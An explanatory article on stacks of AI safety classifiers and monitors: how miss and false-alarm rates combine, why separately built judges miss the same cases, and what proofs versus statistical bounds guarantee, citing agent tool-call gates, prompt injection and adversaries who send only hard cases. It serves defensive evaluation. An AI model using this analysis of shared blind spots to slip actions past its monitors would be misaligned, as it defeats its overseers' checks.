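# Redundant safety classifiers: formal guarantees or empirical reliability

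## What are redundant safety classifiers, and what would count as a guarantee?

A safety classifier is a model or program that labels what an AI system receives, writes or proposes to do as acceptable or not. Developers usually put several around the same system so that one catches what another misses. This overlap makes them redundant. Each safeguard is called a layer, and the layers and the rule that combines their verdicts into one decision are together called a stack. In September 2026, OpenAI listed a typical stack when it described how it prepared its Astra model for release: the model's own trained refusals, safety classifiers that run around the model, and detection of abuse after the fact.

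A developer may claim that a stack of classifiers caught 98 of 100 test cases, that it will miss at most 2% of future cases, or that a certain kind of action cannot happen at all. These claims need different kinds of evidence and offer different kinds of protection.

### What a classifier checks, and where

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, one that sends email and one that transfers money. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that acts through outside tools. Each request to run a tool with particular values, such as a transfer of $400 to a named supplier, is a tool call. Under its three policies, the assistant must never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list, never pay any one recipient more than a fixed cap in a day, and send nothing further once the user revokes its access.

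A classifier can sit at three points around this assistant. At the input, it reads the user's request and, for an agent, the web pages, files and messages the agent opens. These can carry prompt injections, which are instructions an outsider planted to steer the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a classifier that scans this material. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the classifier flags something, the system adds a warning to what the agent reads but doesn't stop the agent. At the output, a classifier reads the finished reply and can withhold it. At the tool call, a classifier reads a proposed action, such as an email or transfer, before it runs. The gate is the point where the system then allows or blocks that action.

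What a safety layer can catch depends on where it runs. According to *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs input checks only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. If an agent in the middle makes a payment, neither check examines the transfer, but a check attached to the transfer tool does. An output check would be too late to stop the payment anyway, because the reply reporting it comes after the money has been sent.

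The classifiers also differ in how they are built. A rule layer matches fixed patterns or conditions and uses no learned model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested one with 174 rules, each a text pattern to look for in the proposed action. Other classifiers learn from labelled examples of violations, so changing the policy requires new examples and retraining. Fortune (2025) reported on classifiers from OpenAI that avoid retraining by taking a written policy as input and applying it to new content. A language model used this way is called a judge.

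The assistant's policies need different kinds of check. To enforce the cap, a program keeps a running total for each recipient each day and refuses any transfer that would push the total over. The running total is necessary because three $400 transfers to one recipient in a day break a $1,000 cap, although none of them looks wrong alone. Revocation is either on or off. The rule on personal data needs two checks. A program can determine exactly whether an address is on the list, but deciding whether an email contains personal data requires interpreting the text, and in Ray's example only a fallible judge can do that.

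### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A miss is a harmful or unauthorised case that a layer or stack lets through, and a false alarm is an acceptable case that it blocks. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that are missed, while the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that are blocked. These different denominators matter a lot when bad cases are rare. Suppose a judge with a 10% miss rate and a 4% false-alarm rate checks 10,000 emails, ten of which contain forbidden personal data. On average, it blocks nine of those ten and about 400 acceptable emails, so nearly all the emails it blocks are acceptable.

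Many classifiers produce a score and flag a case when the score reaches a set value, the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more cases, both harmful and harmless, so misses fall and false alarms rise. A classifier that blocks every email has no misses but also blocks every legitimate email, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

Even the number of misses depends on a scoring choice when a layer can refer a case to a human. Yang's layers could return "review" as well as "allow", "warn" or "block", and one judge returned "review" for 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Counting these as catches assumes that a human reviewer would stop them. Yang had no data on human reviewers, scored everything both ways, and found that the choice reversed five conclusions.

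### Two ways to combine verdicts

In a hypothetical test, two classifiers, A and B, check the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 acceptable emails. A misses 100 of the harmful emails and raises 40 false alarms, while B misses 200 and raises 50. We assume for now that their errors are independent, so B misses 20% of the harmful emails whether or not A missed them.

Under the any-flag rule, the stack blocks an email if either classifier flags it. A harmful email gets through only if both miss it. B misses 20% of the 100 harmful emails that A misses, so 20 get through. An acceptable email gets through only if neither classifier flags it, so 0.96 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 912 get through and the other 88 are false alarms. Under the all-flag rule, the stack blocks an email only if both classifiers flag it. It catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 720 of the harmful emails and misses 280, but it blocks only 2 acceptable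 emails.

| | Misses per 1,000 harmful | False alarms per 1,000 acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 | 40 |
| B alone | 200 | 50 |
| Any flag blocks | 20 | 88 |
| All must flag | 280 | 2 |

Without the assumption of independence, the table's figures become ranges. Under the any-flag rule, misses can range from 0 to 100 and false alarms from 50 to 90, according to bounds that Ray states. In the worst case for misses, B misses everything that A misses, so adding B only adds false alarms. Under the all-flag rule, misses can range from 200 to 300; the upper limit follows from a property that *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives for pairs of medical tests. The failure correlation of two layers is how much more often they miss the same case than independent layers would, and the figure of 20 depends on it.

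Doctors who combine two tests for one disease face the same choice. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) lists the any-flag rule as "believe the positive" and the all-flag rule as "believe the negative". Assuming that the tests are independent is common in medicine too. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* attributes this partly to the fact that manufacturers typically do not report how the results of different tests depend on each other.

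Both rules are in use around AI systems. Claude Code's check on tool calls amounts to an all-flag rule, because it blocks an action only if two passes both flag it. A fast filter checks each action that reaches it, and a slower pass with written reasoning re-examines only the actions the filter flagged. Anthropic reports that the second pass cut false alarms on 10,000 real actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. On a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had approved, it raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) uses the any-flag rule and blocks a conversation turn as soon as one of its gates detects danger, on the ground that averaging scores would dilute a single strong warning.

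With many detectors, a rule that blocks a prompt if any detector flags it, or only if all of them do, can become useless. *ConceptGuard* (2025) combined detectors for concepts that tend to appear in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Its any-flag rule blocked 92.8% of the harmful prompts but also 91.2% of the safe ones. Its all-flag rule blocked no prompts, harmful or safe. A rule based on counting votes blocked 78.8% of the harmful prompts and 21.6% of the safe ones. Layers can also have unequal powers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a design in which the judge cannot overrule a rejection by a mechanical check.

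### Three strengths of claim

Suppose the assistant's developer runs the stack on 100 emails that break the personal-data policy, and it misses two. The 2% miss rate describes only those 100 emails, and it assumes that the testers labelled them correctly and ran the same stack that the developer will deploy. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) classifies such results as "suite contracts" and treats them as records of a test, which do not establish compliance. This caution is warranted because miss rates can vary widely between test sets, even when no attacker is involved. Yang's rule layer missed 6.1% of the actions it should have blocked in one collection, whose makers had patched the rules as they went along, and 52.9% in another, which covered cloud and infrastructure work that the rules did not target.

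A statistical bound covers cases beyond the test set. It is usually a claim that the probability of a violation in a named population of cases is at most some figure, say 2%, with some confidence, say 95%. The 95% describes the method, which would produce a false bound at most one time in twenty if applied to repeated samples. The bound relies on the assumption that future cases resemble the sample. Ray uses a precise version of this assumption called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the sampled violations together with the future ones would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Under that assumption, a developer can use known violations to set a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a target. This guarantee applies to the average over all the samples the developer might have drawn, so it is a little weaker than a statement of confidence about the sample actually drawn.

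Calibrating to a low miss rate can cause a very high rate of false alarms. Ray calibrated 23 judges on a benchmark with 35 violations, using half of the data at a time to set the threshold. At a target miss rate of 5%, every judge blocked everything. The sample size is enough to explain this, because with *n* calibration cases the method cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1), which is above 5% for 17 or 18 cases. At a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of acceptable requests. The method also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration sample, which no longer holds against an adaptive adversary, an attacker who knows the safeguards and adjusts to them.

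A proof covers every case within a specification, which is the exact statement of the property to be proved. The daily cap is a simple example. Each total starts at zero, and the gate admits a transfer only if the new total stays within the cap, so no total ever exceeds it, whatever the model proposes and whoever is steering it. This conclusion doesn't depend on a sample of cases. It does assume that the clock is right, that the specification matches what the owner meant, and that every transfer passes through the gate, a property that security engineers call complete mediation.

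Larger proofs rest on more assumptions. *Containment Verification* (2026) presents a machine-checked proof about the boundary around an AI system. Relying on the proof does not require trusting the AI model, but it does require trusting the policy as written, the match between modelled events and real effects, and the software that checks and compiles the proof. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) adds that the checker must accept only real proofs and that the underlying theory must be consistent. Its title uses logicians' notation for claims about all cases ($\Pi_1$) and claims that a single example can settle ($\Sigma_1$).

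Many safety requirements are never specified. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks for agents and found that 85% stated no verifiable requirement. One told the agent to refuse "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification provides a complete guarantee under specified assumptions, but judged that the methods available at the time could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

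*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks safety claims on one scale. Ad hoc testing is near the bottom, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is at the top. A proof that this probability is zero is a special case of such a bound. Both the bound and the proof are relative to a model of the world. If "guarantee" means that something cannot happen, only a proof qualifies. A statistical bound guarantees a frequency as long as new cases resemble the sample, but a measured rate doesn't guarantee how a classifier will handle the next email.

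### Harmful and unauthorised actions

An action is authorised if someone entitled to permit it has permitted that action, on that target, at that time. Whether it does harm is a separate question. Suppose the user revokes the assistant's access at noon, and the assistant sends a colleague a thank-you note at 12:05. The note is unauthorised, even though it harms nobody. On another day, the user approves a $400 payment to a new supplier whose invoice turns out to be forged. The user loses $400, but the transfer is authorised and all three policies hold, because the payment is within the cap and the assistant's access is in force.

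A classifier that looks for harm will pass the thank-you note, and so will three more of the same kind. All four are right about harm, but the facts that make the note unauthorised are not in its text. Ray built pairs of tool calls with identical actions and instructions, which differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from text that a tool had returned. One call in each pair was authorised, and a classifier that reads only the action can do no better than guess which.

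For authorised security testing, OpenAI advises checking the target, the action and its arguments, the caller's identity and the time window against an approved scope. Anthropic instructs its classifier to check whether the user authorised an action, rather than whether the action serves the user's goal, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, a request to "sort out my bills" would not cover a transfer to a payee the assistant had chosen itself.

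## When do the errors of two classifiers multiply?

The miss rates of two classifiers multiply if their errors are independent, which is why classifiers A and B from the email test, with miss rates of 10% and 20%, would both miss 2% of harmful emails. To find this joint miss rate without assuming independence, score each harmful email 1 for a classifier that misses it and 0 for one that catches it. Each classifier then has a column of ones and zeros. If ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two columns, and p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, the joint miss rate is exactly

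p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This formula rearranges the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two columns is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and ρ is that covariance divided by the product of the columns' standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). The same formula gives the false-alarm rate of an all-flag stack if false-alarm rates replace the miss rates.

For A and B, the square root is 0.12, so the joint miss rate is 2% plus 12% times ρ. A correlation of 0.25 raises it to 5%.

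However the errors depend on each other, the joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, because the better classifier misses every email that both miss. It also can't fall below zero or p₁ + p₂ − 1, whichever is larger. For A and B, the joint miss rate can range from 0% to 10%, so ρ can only lie between about −0.17 and 0.67.

Weak correlation between the layers' errors raises the joint miss rate proportionally more when each layer rarely misses. If two layers each miss 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both miss the same case 0.01% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, this rises to 0.109%, about eleven times as much.

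Adding more classifiers does not overcome the upper limit. Suppose that 1% of harmful emails contain a kind of customer number that the training data never labelled as personal. A hundred classifiers trained on that data could each miss these emails and catch all the other harmful ones, so each classifier and the whole stack would catch 99% of harmful emails. This could happen even if the classifiers were not copies of one another. If each also raised false alarms on its own random 1% of acceptable emails, they would disagree constantly, and a developer might mistake this for diversity. But they would disagree only about acceptable emails, and under the any-flag rule they would together block 63% of those.

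### Why separately built classifiers miss the same cases

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and usually takes the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions cheap. Early advocates of N-version programming hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently.

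Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow. Their argument is about programs and inputs, but it works equally well for classifiers and bad cases. Consider all the classifiers that a given way of building them could produce. The difficulty of a case, θ, is the share of those classifiers that miss it. Now draw two classifiers from this population, with neither choice influencing the other, and give both the same case. The chance that both miss it is θ × θ, so for any single case the errors do multiply. The joint miss rate over all cases is the average of θ², and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

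joint miss rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The average difficulty is the expected miss rate of one classifier. So the errors multiply overall only if the variance is zero, which means that every case is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They illustrated the effect with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. This happens because the coins share the condition, even though neither affects the other.

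The effect can be much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose that 90% of bad cases are easy, and layers miss them 1% of the time, while 10% are hard, and layers miss them half the time. Out of 1,000 bad cases, one layer misses 9 of the 900 easy ones and 50 of the 100 hard ones, for a total of 59, or 5.9%. Squaring that rate would give a joint miss rate of 0.35% for two layers. But 50 of the 59 cases that the first layer misses are hard, and the second layer misses half of those, so about 25 cases, or 2.5%, get past both. A third layer lowers the miss rate to 1.25%, whereas multiplying the individual rates would give 0.02%. Because the first layer removes nearly all the easy cases, each further layer only halves what is left, and five layers would still miss 0.31%.

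The correlation of 0.39 in this example depends on the mix of cases as much as on the layers. An adaptive adversary who sent only hard cases would reduce it to zero, because all the cases would then be equally difficult. The errors would multiply exactly as in the independence formula, and the two layers together would miss 25% of them.

Even very rare hard cases can remove most of the benefit of adding a second version of a program. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of the situations a program meets never cause a failure. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time. Two versions chosen separately both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate given by multiplying their individual failure rates.

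Eckhardt and Lee analysed majority voting, where shared difficulty can make adding versions harmful. If 60% of possible programs fail on some input, a single program fails on it 60% of the time and a majority of three fails 64.8% of the time, and adding more voters raises the rate further. The any-flag rule doesn't have this problem, because an extra layer can never add a miss. Even with milder difficulty, the independence formula greatly overstated the benefit of voting. For programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000, with a spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee considered reasonable, a vote among five versions cut failures by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five under independence. They assumed this spread because nobody had yet measured one.

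All these results are averages over the pairs or groups of classifiers that a process might produce. Two particular classifiers could have no misses in common even if their builders did nothing to ensure it.

### Layers built by different methods

The difficulty argument assumes that both layers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let each version come from its own method of development. A case then has two difficulties, θA for classifiers built by method A and θB for those built by method B. The chance that both miss a given case is θA × θB. Averaged over all cases, this gives a formula that Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, state as

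joint miss rate = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

where pA and pB are the two average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for it. With a single method, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which can't be negative. With two methods it can be, so two layers can do better than independence.

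To see how much this could matter, keep the earlier numbers but let each method have its own hard 10% of cases. Each layer alone still misses 5.9%. The joint miss rate now depends on how far the two hard groups overlap:

| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11% |
| One in ten | 0.35% |
| Half | 1.31% |
| All | 2.51% |

Chance alone would produce an overlap of one in ten, and at that overlap the rate at which both classifiers err equals the product of their individual error rates. With less overlap, the joint rate is lower than that product by up to a factor of three.

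The model is less useful for predicting where a real pair of classifiers falls in such a table. Measuring the difficulty of a case directly would take many classifiers built by each method, and a developer usually has one of each. Visible differences between methods are also weak evidence that their hard cases differ. Two companies might train quite different models on the same labelled examples and end up with the same hard cases, because the examples left the same things out. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate methods among versions for certain systems that need only one version to work, which is the arrangement that corresponds to the any-flag rule. For votes among three versions, they found no simple rule whose conditions anyone could check in practice. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance in the special case where one of the two channels is simple enough that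 it may never fail.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random cases and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on a case if it crashed or got any of 241 results wrong.

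The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, only about 126 shared failures would be expected. Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate how many shared failures should occur by chance, and found that the observed number was 100.51 standard deviations higher. A gap of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

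The published counts also show that the number of shared failures depends heavily on which two programs are paired. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases. The table pairs it with each of three versions from Irvine and gives the number of shared failures expected if the two versions failed independently.

| Partner for version 8 | Partner's own failures | Shared failures | Expected if independent |
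|---|---|---|---|
| Version 20 | 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| Version 22 | 9,656 | 36 | 3.1 |
| Version 24 | 260 | 0 | 0.1 |

Version 20 failed on every case that defeated version 8, so the pair failed together as often as the joint-failure formula allows, even though the two were written at different universities. Version 22 was the least reliable program in the experiment but would have been a far more useful backup for version 8 than version 20, so someone choosing between them by individual failure rate would have picked the wrong one.

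About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The shared faults they examined were mistakes that people tend to make when solving that problem, and Knight and Leveson thought that none came from an ambiguity in the specification.

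The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections and answer them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

One objection was that the programs came from a casual process with too little testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, a lower rate than any published from the UCLA experiments. The 200 tests were only an entry check, on top of whatever testing the students had done themselves. A separate study by Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. This may be because testers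 overlook the same things as programmers.

The critics also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs in which only one pair was identical among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't measure independence. Programs in their experiment had often failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated, and the UCLA study had not reported the statistics needed to check whether its programs did the same. This answer seems right, and it applies to classifiers too, because two classifiers may let the same email through for quite different reasons.

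The UCLA group also argued that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left little room for diversity, compared with the 64-page one in its own study. Knight and Leveson replied that their specification was short because it didn't say how to solve the problem, while the longer one prescribed algorithms and so made the programs more alike. Joseph objected to counting a system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if they gave different wrong answers. That dispute doesn't arise for classifiers that can only allow or block, because any two that miss the same input give the same wrong answer.

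The reply gives the experimenters' side of the argument, so its strongest point is the replication. A group led by David Eckhardt at NASA, which included Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 cases and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The original result still comes from one small problem, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether it would extend to others. They also never concluded that redundancy was useless.

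### How much a second layer still helps

The same data still show a large benefit from adding a second version. The published counts imply that a single version failed on about 702 of the million cases on average, while two versions chosen at random both failed on about 13. If one correct program were enough, adding a second would have cut failures by a factor of about 54, compared with about 1,900 if the versions had failed independently. Majority votes among three versions also did well, failing on 0.004% of cases on average, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of these three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. They also describe an experiment built to commercial standards, in which a second version masked about 70% of the failures the first would have had alone.

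Reliability engineers often summarise this kind of dependence with the beta factor, β. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines it as the probability that, if one channel fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. In its simplest form, the model splits each layer's miss rate p into a shared part, βp, and a separate part, (1 − β)p, and treats the separate parts as independent. Two layers with the same miss rate then have a joint miss rate of about

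βp + ((1 − β)p)²

When p is small, the first term dominates, which is also why correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer without removing it. The second layer still catches most of the cases that the first missed for reasons specific to it, but it doesn't catch the failures they share. No matter how many similar layers a developer adds, the joint rate stays above βp, so the total gain can't exceed a factor of 1/β.

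Littlewood cites hardware data, which he calls scanty, that put β between 0.07 and 0.4. For two layers that each miss 1% of cases, this range gives a joint miss rate of 0.08% to 0.4%. The second layer would therefore cut misses by a factor of 2.5 to 13, compared with 100 if the layers failed independently. AI classifiers may have β values outside this hardware range. Littlewood also repeats an example of a system that works as long as two of its three components do. For the system's failure probability to stay below one in 1,000, each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but must fail less than 0.5% of the time with realistic common causes.

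β can mislead developers who treat it as constant. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of cases, of which 2 percentage points are shared and 8 are separate, so β is 0.2 and the joint miss rate is 2.6%. If the developers then halve the separate errors, each layer misses only 6%, but β rises to 0.33 and the joint miss rate falls only to 2.2%. Littlewood raised this possibility and found little hard evidence about whether it happens. If it does, a β measured on an old pair of classifiers will be too low for an improved pair. To measure the joint miss rate of their own stack, developers need to run all its layers on the same bad cases and count how many get past every one.

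## Do layered AI safeguards fail on the same cases?

Yang made this count for five layers that check an agent's actions before they run. One is the rule layer from a system Yang had built earlier. The other four are models used as judges, namely OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The test set has 1,119 invented actions labeled with the correct verdict, which is to block 560, allow 379 and only warn about 180. The judges received each action without its human-written description, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of bad actions contained a word that revealed the correct verdict. No attacker adapted the actions to the layers.

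Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 bad actions (10.5%). Both missed 29 of the same actions (5.2%), compared with about six (1.1%) if their errors were independent. Opus therefore missed about half of what Haiku missed. The rule layer was less accurate than either judge and missed 13.4%, but only seven actions (1.3%) got past both the rule layer and Opus, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

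### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate if each missed a share *g* of cases, where *g* is the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.105, and ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is 1.32. For the rule layer and Opus, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) is 2.06. So the second judge added about a third of an independent layer, while the rule layer added a whole one.

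If two layers have equal miss rates and miss exactly the same cases, the count is 1. If their miss rates differ, the lowest possible count is higher. This minimum is only 1.06 for the rule layer and Opus, but it is 1.73 in the collection of cloud and infrastructure actions, where the rule layer misses more than half the bad cases. A count of 1.75 there would mean that the layers' misses overlap almost completely.

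Across all the pairs, two judges were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, and the rule layer with one judge was worth 1.80 to 2.13. The second range is based on few shared misses. The rule layer and Opus shared only seven, so the 95% interval for that pair runs from 1.72 to 2.48, which corresponds to a joint miss rate between 0.5% and 2.6%. Yang also formally tested whether the rule layer's misses were close enough to independent of each judge's, and no pair passed. The data therefore show no detectable correlation between the rule layer's misses and the judges', but they do not establish that the misses are independent.

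The pattern was more stable than the miss rates. When Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed model versions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 bad actions and raised 76 false alarms, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95 and raised four in the main run. The rule layer with one judge still scored well above most pairs of judges.

### Why accuracy did not predict what a layer adds

Yang's results suggest that a developer with three judges would catch more bad actions by adding the rule layer than by adding a fourth judge, even though the two have similar miss rates. If sending an action to a human counts as a miss, the judges miss 13.3% of bad actions on average and the rule layer misses 13.9%. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang took the bad actions that got past all three and counted how many each extra layer caught. The rule layer caught between 17 and 28, depending on the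 set, while the remaining judge caught between 0 and 13.

Making the rule layer more accurate did not help the stack. Yang added a pack of patterns for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every set of three judges already caught all the actions that the new patterns caught. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of bad actions alone but still caught two or three that got past each set of judges.

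A layer's value depends on how it performs on the cases that the rest of the stack misses, which its overall miss rate doesn't measure. The layer still needs some competence in the area. In one collection, a rule layer paired with a judge beat two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons. In the cloud collection, where the rules covered little, the rule layer and judge did better in only one of 12.

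GPT-5.5 was the judge that referred 47 bad actions to a human, and these are the five conclusions that changed with the scoring of referrals:

| | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation of its misses with other judges' misses | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons where the rule layer and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
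| Bad actions it catches after the three Claude judges miss them | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, although some are only changes of degree. In each, GPT-5.5 looked more useful when referrals counted as catches. If no human is there to stop the action, eight of the 21 catches in the fourth row no longer count.

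### Judges from different vendors

Three of Yang's judges came from Anthropic, so their shared misses might reflect shared training. Yang therefore added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek and ran it on two of the three collections. Changing the vendor made almost no difference. With referrals counted as misses, the DeepSeek judge paired with any other judge was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. Changing the type of layer had a larger effect, as the DeepSeek judge paired with the rule layer was worth 1.83 layers.

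Larger studies of language models point the same way, although they don't test safety decisions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test used 1,000 items, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. Kohli put this into a standard formula for the effective number of independent votes among *k* judges with average correlation φ:

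effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges can't raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Ambiguous items don't explain the result. Kohli deliberately included items on which the annotators disagreed, so many have no clear right answer, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Asking the models to reason before answering made the result slightly worse, raising the average correlation to 0.456.

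Kohli's comparison with the best judge is about majority voting, where wrong judges can outvote one that is right. An any-flag stack fails only when every layer is wrong, and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items. That is much more than independence predicts (less than one item in 1,000), but much less than the best judge's error rate of 28.2%. By Yang's formula, the nine judges amount to about 2.6 equivalent layers. These results apply only roughly to a stack because the task has three possible answers, and they leave out the false alarms that nine judges would add. But they suggest that correlated judges can still be worth combining when one correct warning is enough.

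In Kohli's panel too, models from different vendors were only slightly less correlated than models from the same vendor. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. If these figures carried over to two safety judges that each miss 10% of cases, the joint-miss formula would give 5.0% for judges from the same family and 4.5% for judges from different ones, compared with 1% under independence. The three most correlated pairs in the panel all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

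*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of this overlap among hundreds of models. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which had answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed only two to seven percentage points more often, after adjusting for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as architecture.

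More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. So a developer who picks the best model from each company may end up with models whose errors overlap more. In Kohli's panel, keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93, partly because there were two fewer judges. Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

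These agreement rates measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They can't be used directly to calculate a joint miss rate, which is how often both models are wrong. They matter more directly when one model judges another's answers, because the judge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company.

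### Shared difficulty or a shared weakness

Judges may miss the same cases because those cases are hard for any layer, or because the judges share a weakness. A developer could cover a weakness that only judges have by adding a different kind of layer, but this would help much less with cases that are hard for any layer.

Yang tried to separate these explanations by scoring each action's difficulty. For any two judges, the score was the share of other layers that missed the action. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54% of the shared misses beyond the number expected if the judges failed independently. Including the rule layer in the score lowered this to 32%. Counting referrals as misses raised the two figures to 62% and 48%.

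This score can't be used to distinguish a hard action from a weakness that all the judges share, because the other judges would miss the action in both cases. Adding the rule layer doesn't solve this, since its misses are a poor guide to what judges find hard. Yang concluded that the data were not enough to determine how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. A separate test looked for one shared weakness, a failure to catch disguised commands. Two judges missed these actions together less often than other actions, but no pair shared more than three such misses, so the test could detect only a strong effect.

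Kohli used human disagreement to measure difficulty and got a much lower figure. Shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement left an average correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.39 in the real data. So most of the overlap in the models' errors came from something other than what people found hard. It could still come from some items being hard for language models but not for people, which Yang's method can't distinguish from a shared weakness.

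### Three questions about a stack under attack

Yang fixed the test cases before running the layers. With an adaptive adversary, the cases depend on the layers, and this changes what it means for two layers to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three questions:

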